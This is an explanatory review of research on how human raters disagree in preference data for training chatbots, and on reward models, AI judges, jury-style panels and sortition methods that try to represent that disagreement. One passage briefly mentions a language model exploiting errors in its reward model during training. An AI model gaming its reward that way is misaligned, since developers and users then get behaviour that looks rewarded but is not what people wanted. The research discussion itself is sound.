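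Preferences counted as diverging when raters favoured opposite responses and at least one preference was more than slight. This happened in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. Significant preferences on both sides were less common, occurring in 74 of the 500 MultiPref test pairs.

The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs to identify the causes. A pair could have more than one.

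| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| One response refuses and the other complies | 5% | 4% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

The necklace question comes from MultiPref, and its two responses had 356 and 53 words. In an example of an unclear request, a user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The user could have wanted either the response that described how robust and scalable the server was or the one that displayed a command prompt.

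Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from raters' individual preferences, with errors in a minority of cases. The table supports this, but it records the researchers' own judgments about why the raters disagreed. Nobody asked the raters for their reasons or had them judge the same pairs again, so some apparent differences in taste may be choices the same rater would reverse a month later.

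*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) reanalyzes MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two experts who had passed a screening rated each pair. The two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1 percent of pairs, so differences between the groups explain only part of the disagreement.

Experts and crowdworkers did sometimes differ consistently. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers, but the groups chose opposite winners on 9.2 percent of these pairs. Either group's labels produced the same ranking of six chatbots, because the differences mostly cancelled out in the averages. The recorded winner of an individual pair can still depend on whom the developer hired.

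### Do reward models notice?

A reward model has no separate output for rater disagreement, but it could assign similar scores to two responses when raters disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training Bradley–Terry models based on Llama 3 8B, one on majority labels and one on every rater's vote. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the response it scored higher in the MultiPref test set.

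| Type of pair | Trained on majority labels | Trained on all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Raters agreed on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Preferences diverged | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Significant preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Both models were as confident about diverging pairs as about agreed ones, and slightly more confident when raters had significant preferences on both sides. The researchers also tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores could identify diverging preferences. Standard reward models had a ROC AUC between 0.40 and 0.49 across the two datasets, whether trained on majority labels or all votes, while guessing would score 0.5. Nemotron, a publicly available model with 70 billion parameters, scored lowest.

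This is surprising at first, because fitting all the votes should produce a small gap for a divided pair and a large one for an agreed pair. One difficulty is that a small gap can mean either that two groups want opposite things or that nobody sees much difference between the responses. In this experiment, ties had the smallest gaps, so looking for small gaps mostly finds pairs that raters considered equally good.

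That doesn't explain why diverging pairs had the same gaps as agreed ones. The formula recovers the vote shares exactly only if one score per response can represent them. Otherwise, training finds the closest fit, as *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026). In the example with a, b and c, the closest fit reversed the preference between a and b even with unlimited votes.

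A real reward model is further constrained because it uses the same parameters to compute every score from the text. Changing them to fit one pair changes the scores of many others. The survey by Halpern and colleagues describes a proof that, in a simple model of this kind, the fitted scores can reverse a preference that all raters share.

The causes of disagreement suggest another explanation, which the study did not test. Suppose most raters like detailed answers and a substantial minority dislikes them. A model that learns the average preference will score a long response much higher than a short one. The pairs that differ most in length would then have the largest score gaps, and they may also divide raters most.

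Training on all votes still lowered the model's average confidence on MultiPref from 0.76 to 0.65, which would weaken the later magnification. With a β of 0.1, the odds for a pair at those averages would be about 430 to 1 instead of 110,000 to 1. But confidence fell by similar amounts on agreed and diverging pairs, much as it does with label smoothing. Reward models that predict a spread of scores can separate the two kinds of pair better (see the next section).

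More recent work with more raters found a similar pattern. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 independent judgments for each example, using open-ended requests such as writing a metaphor about time. Reward models' scores matched human ratings less well on responses the raters disagreed about, even when the overall quality was similar. Some decline is to be expected, because an average of 25 ratings is less precise when the ratings vary widely.

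### Do AI judges notice?

Developers often evaluate chatbots with AI judges, language models that compare responses in place of people. Jiang and colleagues found that these judges matched human ratings less well on divisive responses too. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a judge that could declare a tie would do so when people disagreed. On MultiPref, it picked a winner for 73.8 percent of diverging pairs and 73.1 percent of agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, it picked a winner slightly less often for diverging pairs, at 57.3 percent compared with 64.6 percent for agreed ones.

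Naming a winner is reasonable if the question is which response most people would prefer. It becomes a problem when a benchmark uses these verdicts to measure quality, because a chatbot can then lose points for a defensible policy. When raters disagreed about whether the chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge chose the compliant response in 68 percent of cases and the refusal in 18 percent.

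Responses that asked for clarification also scored lower. On unclear requests, a judge gave them an average of 6.9 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for responses that covered several interpretations. Some people would prefer the question, especially if the alternative is a page of text about things they didn't ask for.

Newer judges also agree with some people more than others. When Jha tested three open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma series on MultiPref, all three agreed more often with the crowdworkers' majority than with the experts', by 4 to 7 percentage points. Jha first suspected that unreliable judging was hiding a larger difference, but the most consistent judges showed the smallest difference, and the cause is still unknown.

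The order of the responses mattered more than which people the judges were compared with. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the judges' preferences on 24 to 45 percent of pairs, so a confident verdict from one of these judges is poor evidence that people would agree.

### Does preferring one response mean rejecting the other?

A comparison forces raters to rank two responses, even if they would be happy with either. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that this format may itself produce the agreement on a single best response that RLHF assumes. They asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge responses to questions about topics such as religion, language and work. For each of 107 prompts, three participants marked each of three responses as acceptable or not.

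One of their examples is the question of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. An annotator may prefer one date and still accept the other, but a reward model trained only on which answer was preferred gets no information about whether the other was acceptable.

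Participants accepted more than one response in 225 of 321 cases. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two responses were acceptable to two or more of the three participants. Choosing a single winner on those prompts would discard at least one response that most participants had accepted.

The 79 percent is weaker evidence of consensus than it appears. Participants accepted 65 percent of the responses they saw. If each had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two responses with majority support. The study shows that people often accept several responses, but the 79 percent is not evidence that they agree on which ones. Chua and colleagues also didn't ask anyone to choose between these responses, so they couldn't measure how often a forced choice produces a winner that raters would not otherwise have singled out.

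Their distinction still changes what a 70–30 split means. If the three raters who prefer the short answer about necklaces would also accept the long one, they lose little when a chatbot almost always gives the long one. If the three are low-income students who need to hear about a grant, they lose much more when it almost always gives the majority's answer. The comparison data can be identical in both cases. Asking raters whether each response is acceptable, as well as which one they prefer, would help a developer tell the two cases apart.

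## Can a reward model represent disagreement?

A reward model that gives each response a single score can't distinguish a pair that nobody feels strongly about from one that divides raters into opposing camps. Two kinds of reward model are meant to preserve this difference without requiring a decision about whose preferences should count. A distributional reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response. A pairwise-calibrated one consists of several scoring functions that vote.

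### Predicting a mean and a variance

In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, each response has a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. The standard deviation should reflect how much the response's value depends on things the model can't observe, such as who is judging. If the scores of A and B follow independent bell curves, then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

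where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. More data won't necessarily shrink σ, because it describes variation between judgments and not the uncertainty of a small sample. A second version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two camps with few people in between.

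Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF. Raters were asked to choose the more helpful response in half of its comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the model's input didn't include which instruction they had been given. The researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that the responses explain. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness data alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness data alone, and 0.53 for the two combined. The lower value for the combined data shows that the method detected missing information. Here that information was the raters' instructions, so the result doesn't show that the method can detect differences in taste.

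The method did poorly on ordinary preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that on MultiPref it gave the higher mean to the response a rater preferred in only 53 percent of comparisons, while a Bradley–Terry model scored the preferred response higher in 66 percent. Their own version also learns from ties and from how strongly raters preferred a response. It predicts a bell curve for the difference between the two responses' scores, and fixed thresholds divide the curve into ranges, one for each label. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference. Training brings the predicted share of each label close to the actual share.

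The table shows why the strength of preferences matters. It applies these thresholds to two invented pairs, each with 70 percent of the curve on A's side of zero.

| Mean difference | Standard deviation | Significantly A | Slightly A | Tie | Slightly B | Significantly B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 1 | 16% | 35% | 34% | 13% | 2% |
| 1.57 | 3 | 51% | 13% | 12% | 9% | 15% |

A wins 70 percent of the time in both pairs, so the win rate alone does not distinguish them. But on the second pair, 15 percent of raters have a significant preference for B.

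Zhang and colleagues scored each model on accuracy and, using ROC AUC, on how well it separated diverging preferences from agreed ones.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.663 | 0.458 | 0.683 | 0.482 |
| Mean and variance, 2023 version | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.574 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, Zhang and colleagues | 0.664 | 0.615 | 0.684 | 0.582 |
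| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 0.659 | 0.648 |

The new version detects disagreement better at no cost in accuracy, but a score of 0.615 is still modest when guessing would score 0.5.

The scores from ordinary reward models, used here as single-score baselines, also contain some information about what divides raters. On MultiPref, Nemotron scored 0.400 when a small gap between two scores was treated as a sign of disagreement. Treating a large gap as the sign instead would reverse the ranking and give 0.600, nearly as good as the variance model. However, nobody would have known to use that rule before seeing the results, and it might fail on other data.

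### Can comparisons reveal the variance?

If a developer records only which response won, the data don't determine the scale of the variance, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. The fixed thresholds for slight and significant preferences set the scale, but many datasets don't record preference strength.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that two extra labels per response solve the problem. One label records whether the response's quality exceeds a low threshold, and the other whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and judgments of a response follow a bell curve, with 84 percent above the first threshold and 50 percent above the second. Half of a bell curve lies above its mean, so the mean is 1. About 84 percent lies above the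 point one standard deviation below the mean, so that point is −1 and the standard deviation is 2.

The proof needs the probability that a judgment exceeds each threshold, but the labels in the experiments came from another reward model or from a DeepSeek language model acting as a judge. A judge that gives each response one score provides no information about how people differ over it, so the variance the model learned doesn't necessarily measure human disagreement.

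Accuracy did improve on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With MultiPref as the training data, a small Bradley–Terry model trained on vote shares scored 71.7 percent, and a mean-and-variance model without extra labels from stronger models scored 73.2 percent. Versions with those labels scored 78.4 to 82.1 percent. The labels could account for much of the gain, since none of the baselines had them. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, the Bradley–Terry model scored 59.3 percent, slightly higher than the 58.2 percent of a version with labels from DeepSeek.

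### What could a training run do with the variance?

Developers could remove divisive pairs from the training data or handle them separately. Zhang and colleagues point out that predicting disagreement costs less than collecting several ratings for every pair. They tried similar filtering on WildBench, a benchmark in which an AI judge scores responses to real user requests. Their model ranked the prompts by how likely responses were to receive both the lowest and the highest score, and they read the 50 most divisive. In 21 of these, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and the AI judge always favoured complying. Another eight requests were unclear, and chatbots that asked for clarification lost in five of six cases.

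Another option is to penalise responses whose predicted scores vary widely. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored each response by the first percentile of its predicted scores, which for a bell curve is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. They tested this on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful response above a safe one for 25.1 percent of the prompts. A second model, which predicts a probability for each score, made this error on 32.1 percent of the prompts when responses were ranked by mean score and 13.4 percent when they were ranked by the first percentile. This second model's accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the standard model.

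Caution of this kind suits harmful requests, but it can make things worse for a minority with a strong need. In the admissions chatbot example, suppose mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 5 points to the 20 percent of users who need it and −0.5 to everyone else, compared with 0 for leaving it out. The mean is 0.6, so a model that had learned these values would favour mentioning the grant. But the standard deviation is 2.2, which puts the first percentile of the bell curve at about −4.5, although no user loses more than 0.5. The minority's high scores widen the curve and so increase the penalty, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant.

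### Letting several reward functions vote

In their 2025 paper on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward model with a set of weighted reward functions. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the share of the total weight on functions that score A higher equals the share of raters who prefer A. The error is the average squared difference between the two shares.

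If seven of ten raters prefer A, a single function that ranks A higher has a squared error of (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. Three equally weighted functions, two of which rank A higher, have an error of (0.667 − 0.7)², or about 0.001. Two functions with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 could match this split exactly, but the weights are the same for every pair, so they couldn't match a 60–40 split on another pair.

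A Bradley–Terry model can also predict 70 percent for a single pair. Halpern and colleagues count votes because a chatbot trained on one score tends to give the higher-scoring response almost every time, whatever the predicted probability. They would train a separate chatbot on each reward function. A developer could then show users several answers, let each user choose a chatbot, or pick a chatbot at random according to the weights.

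Halpern and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a perfectly calibrated set, even for a single prompt where the split on every pair of responses is known. For ten responses, 46 functions are always enough, so the size of the set is not the obstacle.

An approximate match is much less demanding. Suppose we choose k raters at random and give each one a reward function that reproduces their preferences. If a share p of all raters prefer A, the share of these functions that prefer A estimates p with an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). Some choice of k raters must do at least as well as the average, so 25 functions can bring the squared error down to 0.01, or an error of about 10 percentage points, however many raters and prompts there are. This proves that such a set exists, but a developer can't build it this way because nobody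 observes a rater's preferences on every pair.

A calibrated set could still include a function that represents extreme views. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove outliers with only a limited loss of calibration, but the guarantee is useful only for very accurate sets. If the error is 0.01 and at most a tenth of the weight can be removed, a function would have to disagree with raters more than 100 percent of the time to count as an outlier, which is impossible. They also prove that results on a large enough sample carry over to new data, and that larger sets need more comparisons.

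In practice, they train the functions one at a time, fitting the first to the vote shares and each later one to the error that remains. If the first function chooses A on the 70–30 pair, the remaining error is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3, which pushes the second towards B. They recalculate all the weights after adding each function.

Halpern and colleagues trained eight reward functions, based on Llama 3 8B, on each of four datasets. On new prompts, sets of two to four functions had a lower error than any single function could achieve, even one that always matched the majority preference. The improvement levelled off at about six functions.

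That test is easy to pass when raters disagree a lot. If the majority's share on a pair is p, always predicting the majority's choice has a squared error of (1 − p)², and predicting a 50–50 split has a squared error of (p − 0.5)². The difference is 0.75 − p, so the 50–50 prediction wins whenever the majority's share averages less than 75 percent. That share averaged 63 percent on MultiPref and 74 percent on HelpSteer2. Two equally weighted functions that always favored opposite responses would therefore beat any single function on those datasets, even if they had learned nothing about the raters. The trained functions were not opposites, but the comparison can't show how much they learned.

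The other two datasets, where the majority averaged 76 and 84 percent, are better evidence, although the "raters" in the first were other reward models.

### Which views belong together?

Pairwise calibration needs several raters for each comparison, which few public datasets have, but it doesn't require a record of which rater cast which vote. Without that record, however, vote shares can't show which preferences the same people hold. Suppose a prompt has four responses, one for each combination of length (long or short) and format (bullet points or plain paragraphs). The table shows two possible groups of raters, each split into equal halves, and how each half ranks the responses from best to worst.

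| | First half of the raters | Second half of the raters |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Long bulleted, long plain, short bulleted, short plain | Short plain, short bulleted, long plain, long bulleted |
| Group 2 | Long plain, long bulleted, short plain, short bulleted | Short bulleted, short plain, long bulleted, long plain |

In both groups, the second half ranks the responses in the reverse order of the first half, so every pair of responses splits 50–50. Reward functions that reproduce group 1 perfectly are therefore also perfectly calibrated for group 2. But chatbots trained on them would give long bulleted answers and short plain ones, which nobody in group 2 ranks first.

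More votes would only confirm the 50–50 splits. Rater identifiers would solve the problem, because the developer could see whether the people who chose long answers also chose bullet points. Halpern and colleagues suggest asking raters to rank larger sets of responses or pick the best of several. With pairs alone, they aim only for a set of reward functions that matches the votes and don't try to recover the groups of raters who cast them.

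A new user's answers can also supply some of the missing information. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) represent each behaviour as a vector and subtract the rejected one from the preferred one. Principal component analysis of the crowd's data then finds the main directions in which these differences vary, which show what people disagree about. To adapt the system to a new user, the user compares a few pairs of behaviours, and the system weights the directions to fit the answers.

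The experiments used simulated driving and robot tasks, and each simulated user wanted one outcome. In a kitchen, for example, one user wanted the robot to open the microwave and another to move the kettle. The table compares a version that learned from annotator identifiers with one that did not.

| Possible kitchen tasks | Preferences predicted, with identifiers | Preferences predicted, without | Robot's success, with identifiers | Robot's success, without |
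|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 33% |
| 3 | 84% | 83% | 80% | 24% |
| 4 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 5% |

Without identifiers, the system predicted users' preferences nearly as well but was much worse at training a robot to satisfy them. The two versions also learned their vectors differently, so the identifiers may not explain the whole gap. The results show that a reward model can predict preferences well and still work poorly for training.

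### Weighting raters by reliability

Some recent work again treats disagreement as error. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses a Dawid–Skene-style model of preferences in which the hidden true answer is A, B or a tie. The method removes comparisons whose most probable answer is a tie. It then trains the language model with direct preference optimisation or a similar technique, giving more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree.

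With the standard settings and equally reliable raters, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88, a 70–30 pair 0.56 and an evenly split pair 0.50. Contested pairs therefore count for more than half as much as unanimous ones. Removing ties is more drastic, because 29 percent of MultiPref comparisons are classed as ties, up from 12 percent under ordinary voting, and all of them are dropped from the training data.

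Huang and colleagues say the hidden answer need not be objectively correct. But the method still scores raters by how often they match it, so someone who consistently prefers short answers will seem unreliable if most raters prefer long ones. The reliability scores have other problems too. Most of the raters with very low scores on MultiPref had labelled only a few pairs. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as a person. Most results improved there as well, which suggests that part of the benefit doesn't come from identifying unreliable people.

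*PEBS* (2026) corrects for differences between raters without treating any of them as less reliable. It estimates how each rater uses a 0–100 scale and pulls the estimates towards one another, a form of partial pooling. A harsh rater's scores can then count as much as a generous rater's.

### What happens to the language model?

Most of this evidence is about reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured jailbreaks by checking which of two existing responses a reward model scored higher, so their figures don't measure what a chatbot trained on those scores would write. Zhang and colleagues left training language models on distributional rewards to future work.

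As a substitute for training separate chatbots, Halpern and colleagues had an unchanged language model write 100 responses to each prompt, then selected the one each reward function scored highest. When the prompt asked whether the Bible is based on facts, the responses selected for the first five functions were all cautious and differed mainly in length and emphasis. When it asked for the most difficult sport, the first and fifth functions gave the same response the highest score. The researchers chose these prompts as illustrations, so the selected responses may vary less on typical prompts.

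Fang and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model and scored its responses with a larger reward model. Scores stayed high when they trained it with their anchored rewards, but soon fell when they used majority labels or the plain mean-and-variance model. When they used the anchored reward model to pick the best of several responses, selecting by a lower percentile also helped. Modelling variance may therefore stop a language model from exploiting errors in its reward model. But the larger reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't show whether the training served people with minority preferences any better.

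Huang and colleagues ran the most extensive tests of trained language models. With direct preference optimisation on MultiPref, their method raised Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6 to 38.3 percent, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. Qwen2.5 7B gained about one point on AlpacaEval 2 and lost about one on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks rely on AI judges, which may pick a winner as readily when people disagree as when they agree.

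The most extensive evidence from trained language models is thus for a method that discards disagreement, while the evidence for methods that preserve it comes mainly from reward models. None of these studies asked people on both sides of a split to rate chatbots trained with each kind of method. That would test more directly whether preserving disagreement more often gives the smaller side answers it likes.

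## Can a chosen panel of raters shape a language model?

If a trained chatbot will mostly give one kind of answer, a developer can still choose whose preferences decide which. Jury learning lets developers make that choice for comments, and a similar procedure could supply the reward for training a language model:

1. Collect people's ratings of chatbot responses, with an identifier for each rater, and train an annotator model on them.
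2. Fill the seats of a panel with groups or particular raters.
3. Whenever the language model writes a response during training, predict the score that each panel member would give it.
4. Combine the scores into one number and use it as the reward.

Suppose group X would give response A 5 out of 5 and group Y would give it 2, while both would give response B 3.5. Two panels of twelve would give A these average scores:

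seven from X and five from Y: (7 × 5 + 5 × 2) / 12 = 3.75

five from X and seven from Y: (5 × 5 + 7 × 2) / 12 = 3.25

B scores 3.5 with either panel, so the first panel picks A and the second picks B. A rule that protects the worse-off group would instead use the lowest score on the panel, which is 2 for A and 3.5 for B, so it would pick B whenever the panel includes both groups.

Training magnifies these small differences. If the starting model is equally likely to give either response, and training uses the usual penalty for moving away from that model with a β of 0.1, the chatbot would give A 92 percent of the time under the first panel and 8 percent under the second. Changing two panel members reverses the response nearly every user sees, including users in the group that preferred the other one. The choice of panel changes whose preferences the chatbot follows, but it doesn't make the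 chatbot's answers more varied.

### How should the scores be combined?

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, formalise this idea as a "jury-pluralistic" benchmark. Such a benchmark scores a response separately for each juror, then combines the scores with an openly stated welfare function. They suggest a family of functions with one adjustable setting, α:

w = [ (1/n) Σᵢ jᵢ^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

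Here jᵢ is juror i's score and n is the number of jurors. An α of 0 gives the plain average, and larger values give more weight to low scores. At α = 1, where the formula would divide by zero, the function is the geometric mean. The table applies the function to the example, in which B scores 3.5 under every rule.

| Rule | α | Score of A with seven X seats | X seats A needs to beat B |
|---|---|---|---|
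| Average | 0 | 3.75 | 7 |
| Geometric mean | 1 | 3.41 | 8 |
| Harmonic mean | 2 | 3.08 | 9 |
| Lowest score | Infinite | 2.00 | 12 |

With seven X seats, A stops winning once α passes about 0.75. So users can't predict which response the panel will favour just from how many seats each group has.

Under the lowest-score rule, one seat gives a group as much influence as several. But a single badly predicted score can decide the result, whereas averaging over many jurors would dilute the error.

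Averaging has a different weakness, because it gives more influence to people who use the ends of the scale. If group X gave A 4.25 instead of 5, the panel with seven X seats would choose B, with an average score of 3.5 to A's 3.31. X's members might have given the lower score because they like A less, or because they avoid top marks. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that people's scores may not be comparable, and that averaging can give fanatics too much influence.

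They also suggest counting the jurors whose score passes a threshold. With a threshold of 3, B satisfies all twelve jurors and A satisfies only those from X. This is close to asking whether each person finds a response acceptable.

The paper defines this type of benchmark but does not build one. It cites an early, related method from DeepMind, where Bakker and colleagues trained a language model in 2022 to write consensus statements. People preferred the model's statements to any written by a single person.

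### Letting a panel vote on finished responses

A panel can also choose between responses without any further training of the language model. In the system that Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes, the language model writes several candidate responses, simulated jurors rank them, and the user sees the winner. Each juror's score for a response y is a weighted sum of a few shared scoring functions:

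Rₙ(y) = Σₖ wₙₖ Vₖ(y)

The functions Vₖ are the same for everyone, and the weights wₙₖ are specific to juror n, so adding a juror requires estimating only a few weights. Freedman cites work that estimated them from ten comparisons per person.

With this design, averaging the jurors' scores gives the same result as scoring with their average weights, so one ordinary reward model could replace the whole panel. Freedman's jurors vote by ranking instead, which avoids this problem and prevents people who use extreme ratings from gaining influence.

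The main voting rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first-choice votes. Adding a near-copy of a response doesn't change the result, but it can under Borda count.

Freedman tested the system on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Each had weights for six moral concerns, such as equality and respect for authority. After 20 simulated comparisons per person, the estimated jurors ordered 86 to 91 percent of response pairs the same way as the people they represented.

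On a question about gender equality, juries of 30 from each century chose three different responses. Mixed juries usually chose the sixteenth century's favourite under instant-runoff voting (67 percent of 200 random juries) but the twentieth century's under Borda count (66 percent). The sixteenth-century jurors agreed with one another most, which helps their favourite under a rule that depends on first choices, while Borda count tends to favour compromises.

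Freedman set the weights behind these results by hand, so the results illustrate the mechanism but don't show how real people would vote. They also show that the choice of voting rule can matter most when a panel is diverse, which is when a developer has most reason to use a panel.

Freedman's larger aim is to keep a system up to date as values change by recruiting new jurors and retiring old ones. If the population's values drift by at most δ between recruitment rounds, a panel drawn equally from the last ω rounds is out of date by at most (ω − 1)δ/2 on average. Keeping jurors longer makes the panel larger, which reduces sampling error, but it also makes the panel more out of date.

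### Training on a real panel's preferences

Instead of simulating jurors, a developer can select real raters and train only on their comparisons. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) does this with sortition, the lottery method that citizens' assemblies use to choose members. An algorithm draws a panel that meets demographic quotas. A softer version keeps everyone's preferences but weights each rater by their chance of selection.

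The raters came from PRISM, a dataset Kirk and colleagues published in 2024 of feedback on chatbots from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The study compared the trained models using a 75-clause constitution, or list of principles, derived from a representative panel in the United States. Models trained on the drawn panel ranked above those trained on the weighted data, which ranked above those trained on all of PRISM.

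A smaller but better-chosen set of raters can thus produce a model that fits a given standard more closely. But the standard came from Americans, so it may favour training panels that resemble the American population. The result doesn't show that people elsewhere would prefer the model.

Unlike a simulated jury, this method also cannot score a new response on the panel's behalf. To change the panel, the developer must retrain the model on different people's comparisons, and a group with few raters can supply only a few comparisons.

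### What happens when one group's ratings train the model?

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed experiment on how raters affect a trained model. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, which produced 27,375 ratings.

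An uncensored language model wrote the responses, sometimes after being told, for example, to answer as a believer in patriarchy. In one example, the prompt was a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid", and the response gave reasons as if this were true. The 1,761 items had an average of about three raters each, who gave different ratings 85 percent of the time.

Ali and colleagues report that men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. The 18 percent is a difference in odds, so if 40 percent of women agreed that a response was toxic, about 35 percent of men would. Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness.

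The researchers then fine-tuned seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on the ratings of one group at a time. They used direct preference optimisation, with the higher-rated response as the preferred one. In each comparison, they used the same number of ratings from both groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored what the fine-tuned models wrote.

| Groups compared | Quality scored | Difference between the resulting models |
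|---|---|---|
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals minus conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black raters | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but they were small on scales from 0 to 1, even though each "panel" consisted entirely of one group. One likely reason is that members of the same group disagreed with each other. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within each group, so a model trained on one group's ratings was still trained on conflicting ratings.

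The emotional awareness scores are also hard to interpret. Black raters found the original responses more emotionally aware than White raters did, so the two groups may have been judging by different standards. GPT-4o-mini scored the finished models by its own standard, so its lower scores for models trained on Black raters' feedback are not evidence that Black users would find those models less emotionally aware.

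### Did keeping every rating represent minority views?

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement. The table shows how much each reduced toxicity compared with the original models. The number of labels for full consensus is estimated from the overall rate of disagreement.

| Method | Labels available for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
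| Average, rounded to the nearest rating | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Only items with full agreement | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives.

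Keeping every rating gave three times as many training labels as majority voting, and requiring full agreement gave about a seventh as many. The paper doesn't report how many training pairs each method produced, so its results can't separate the effect of having more data from the effect of preserving disagreement. The poor result for full agreement could easily be due to a lack of data.

The number of labels can't be the whole explanation, because averaging used as many labels as majority voting and achieved about 95 percent of the reduction from keeping every rating. But averaging also discards the disagreement, since ratings of 1 and 5 have the same average as two ratings of 3. Its success suggests that the benefit came from using information from every rater, whether or not the model could learn that they had disagreed.

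Majority voting was also unusually weak here. With about three raters and five possible ratings, many items probably had no single most common rating, so the label was a random choice among the tied ratings. This would explain why majority voting did barely better than using a single rating. With ten raters per item, the gap between majority voting and averaging might be much smaller.

Lower toxicity also doesn't show that the models represented minority views. If most raters call a response toxic and a minority considers it harmless, a model that gave the minority more influence would write more such responses and get a higher toxicity score. This happened with men in the group experiment, who rated responses as less toxic and whose ratings produced models with higher toxicity scores. A model that followed men's ratings more faithfully would therefore do worse on this measure.

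The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to score the toxicity of the models' responses, after two experts had checked 50 of its judgments and agreed with 85 percent of them. That check supports the toxicity scores, but it doesn't test whose views the models reflect. To find out whether the models served minority raters better, the researchers would have had to show those raters the responses.

When Ali and colleagues converted ratings into rewards between 0 and 1 for reinforcement learning, toxicity fell by only 0.020, compared with 0.159 for direct preference optimisation on the same data. Jury-style training might do better, because it would use a predictor to score the responses the model writes as it learns. The paper describes no such predictor, so its result is only weak evidence against jury-style training.

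### What data would a panel need?

Besides rater identifiers, a dataset for simulated panels needs enough ratings from each person. Ali and colleagues had many raters, but each judged only five items, which is probably too few to predict how that person would rate a new response.

Several people should also rate the same responses. PRISM records who its raters were, but its participants held their own conversations, so they seldom judged the same text. An annotator model can partly compensate by learning from similar responses. But a developer needs overlapping ratings to compare a panel's predicted verdict with a real one, as Gordon and colleagues did using comments that had ten raters each.

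The responses must also differ in ways that divide people. In the example with groups X and Y, both groups rate B at 3.5. If raters saw only responses like B, the two groups' ratings would be identical, and no model could learn from them that X loves A and Y dislikes it. The same problem occurs during training, because a panel can't reward a kind of response that the language model never writes.

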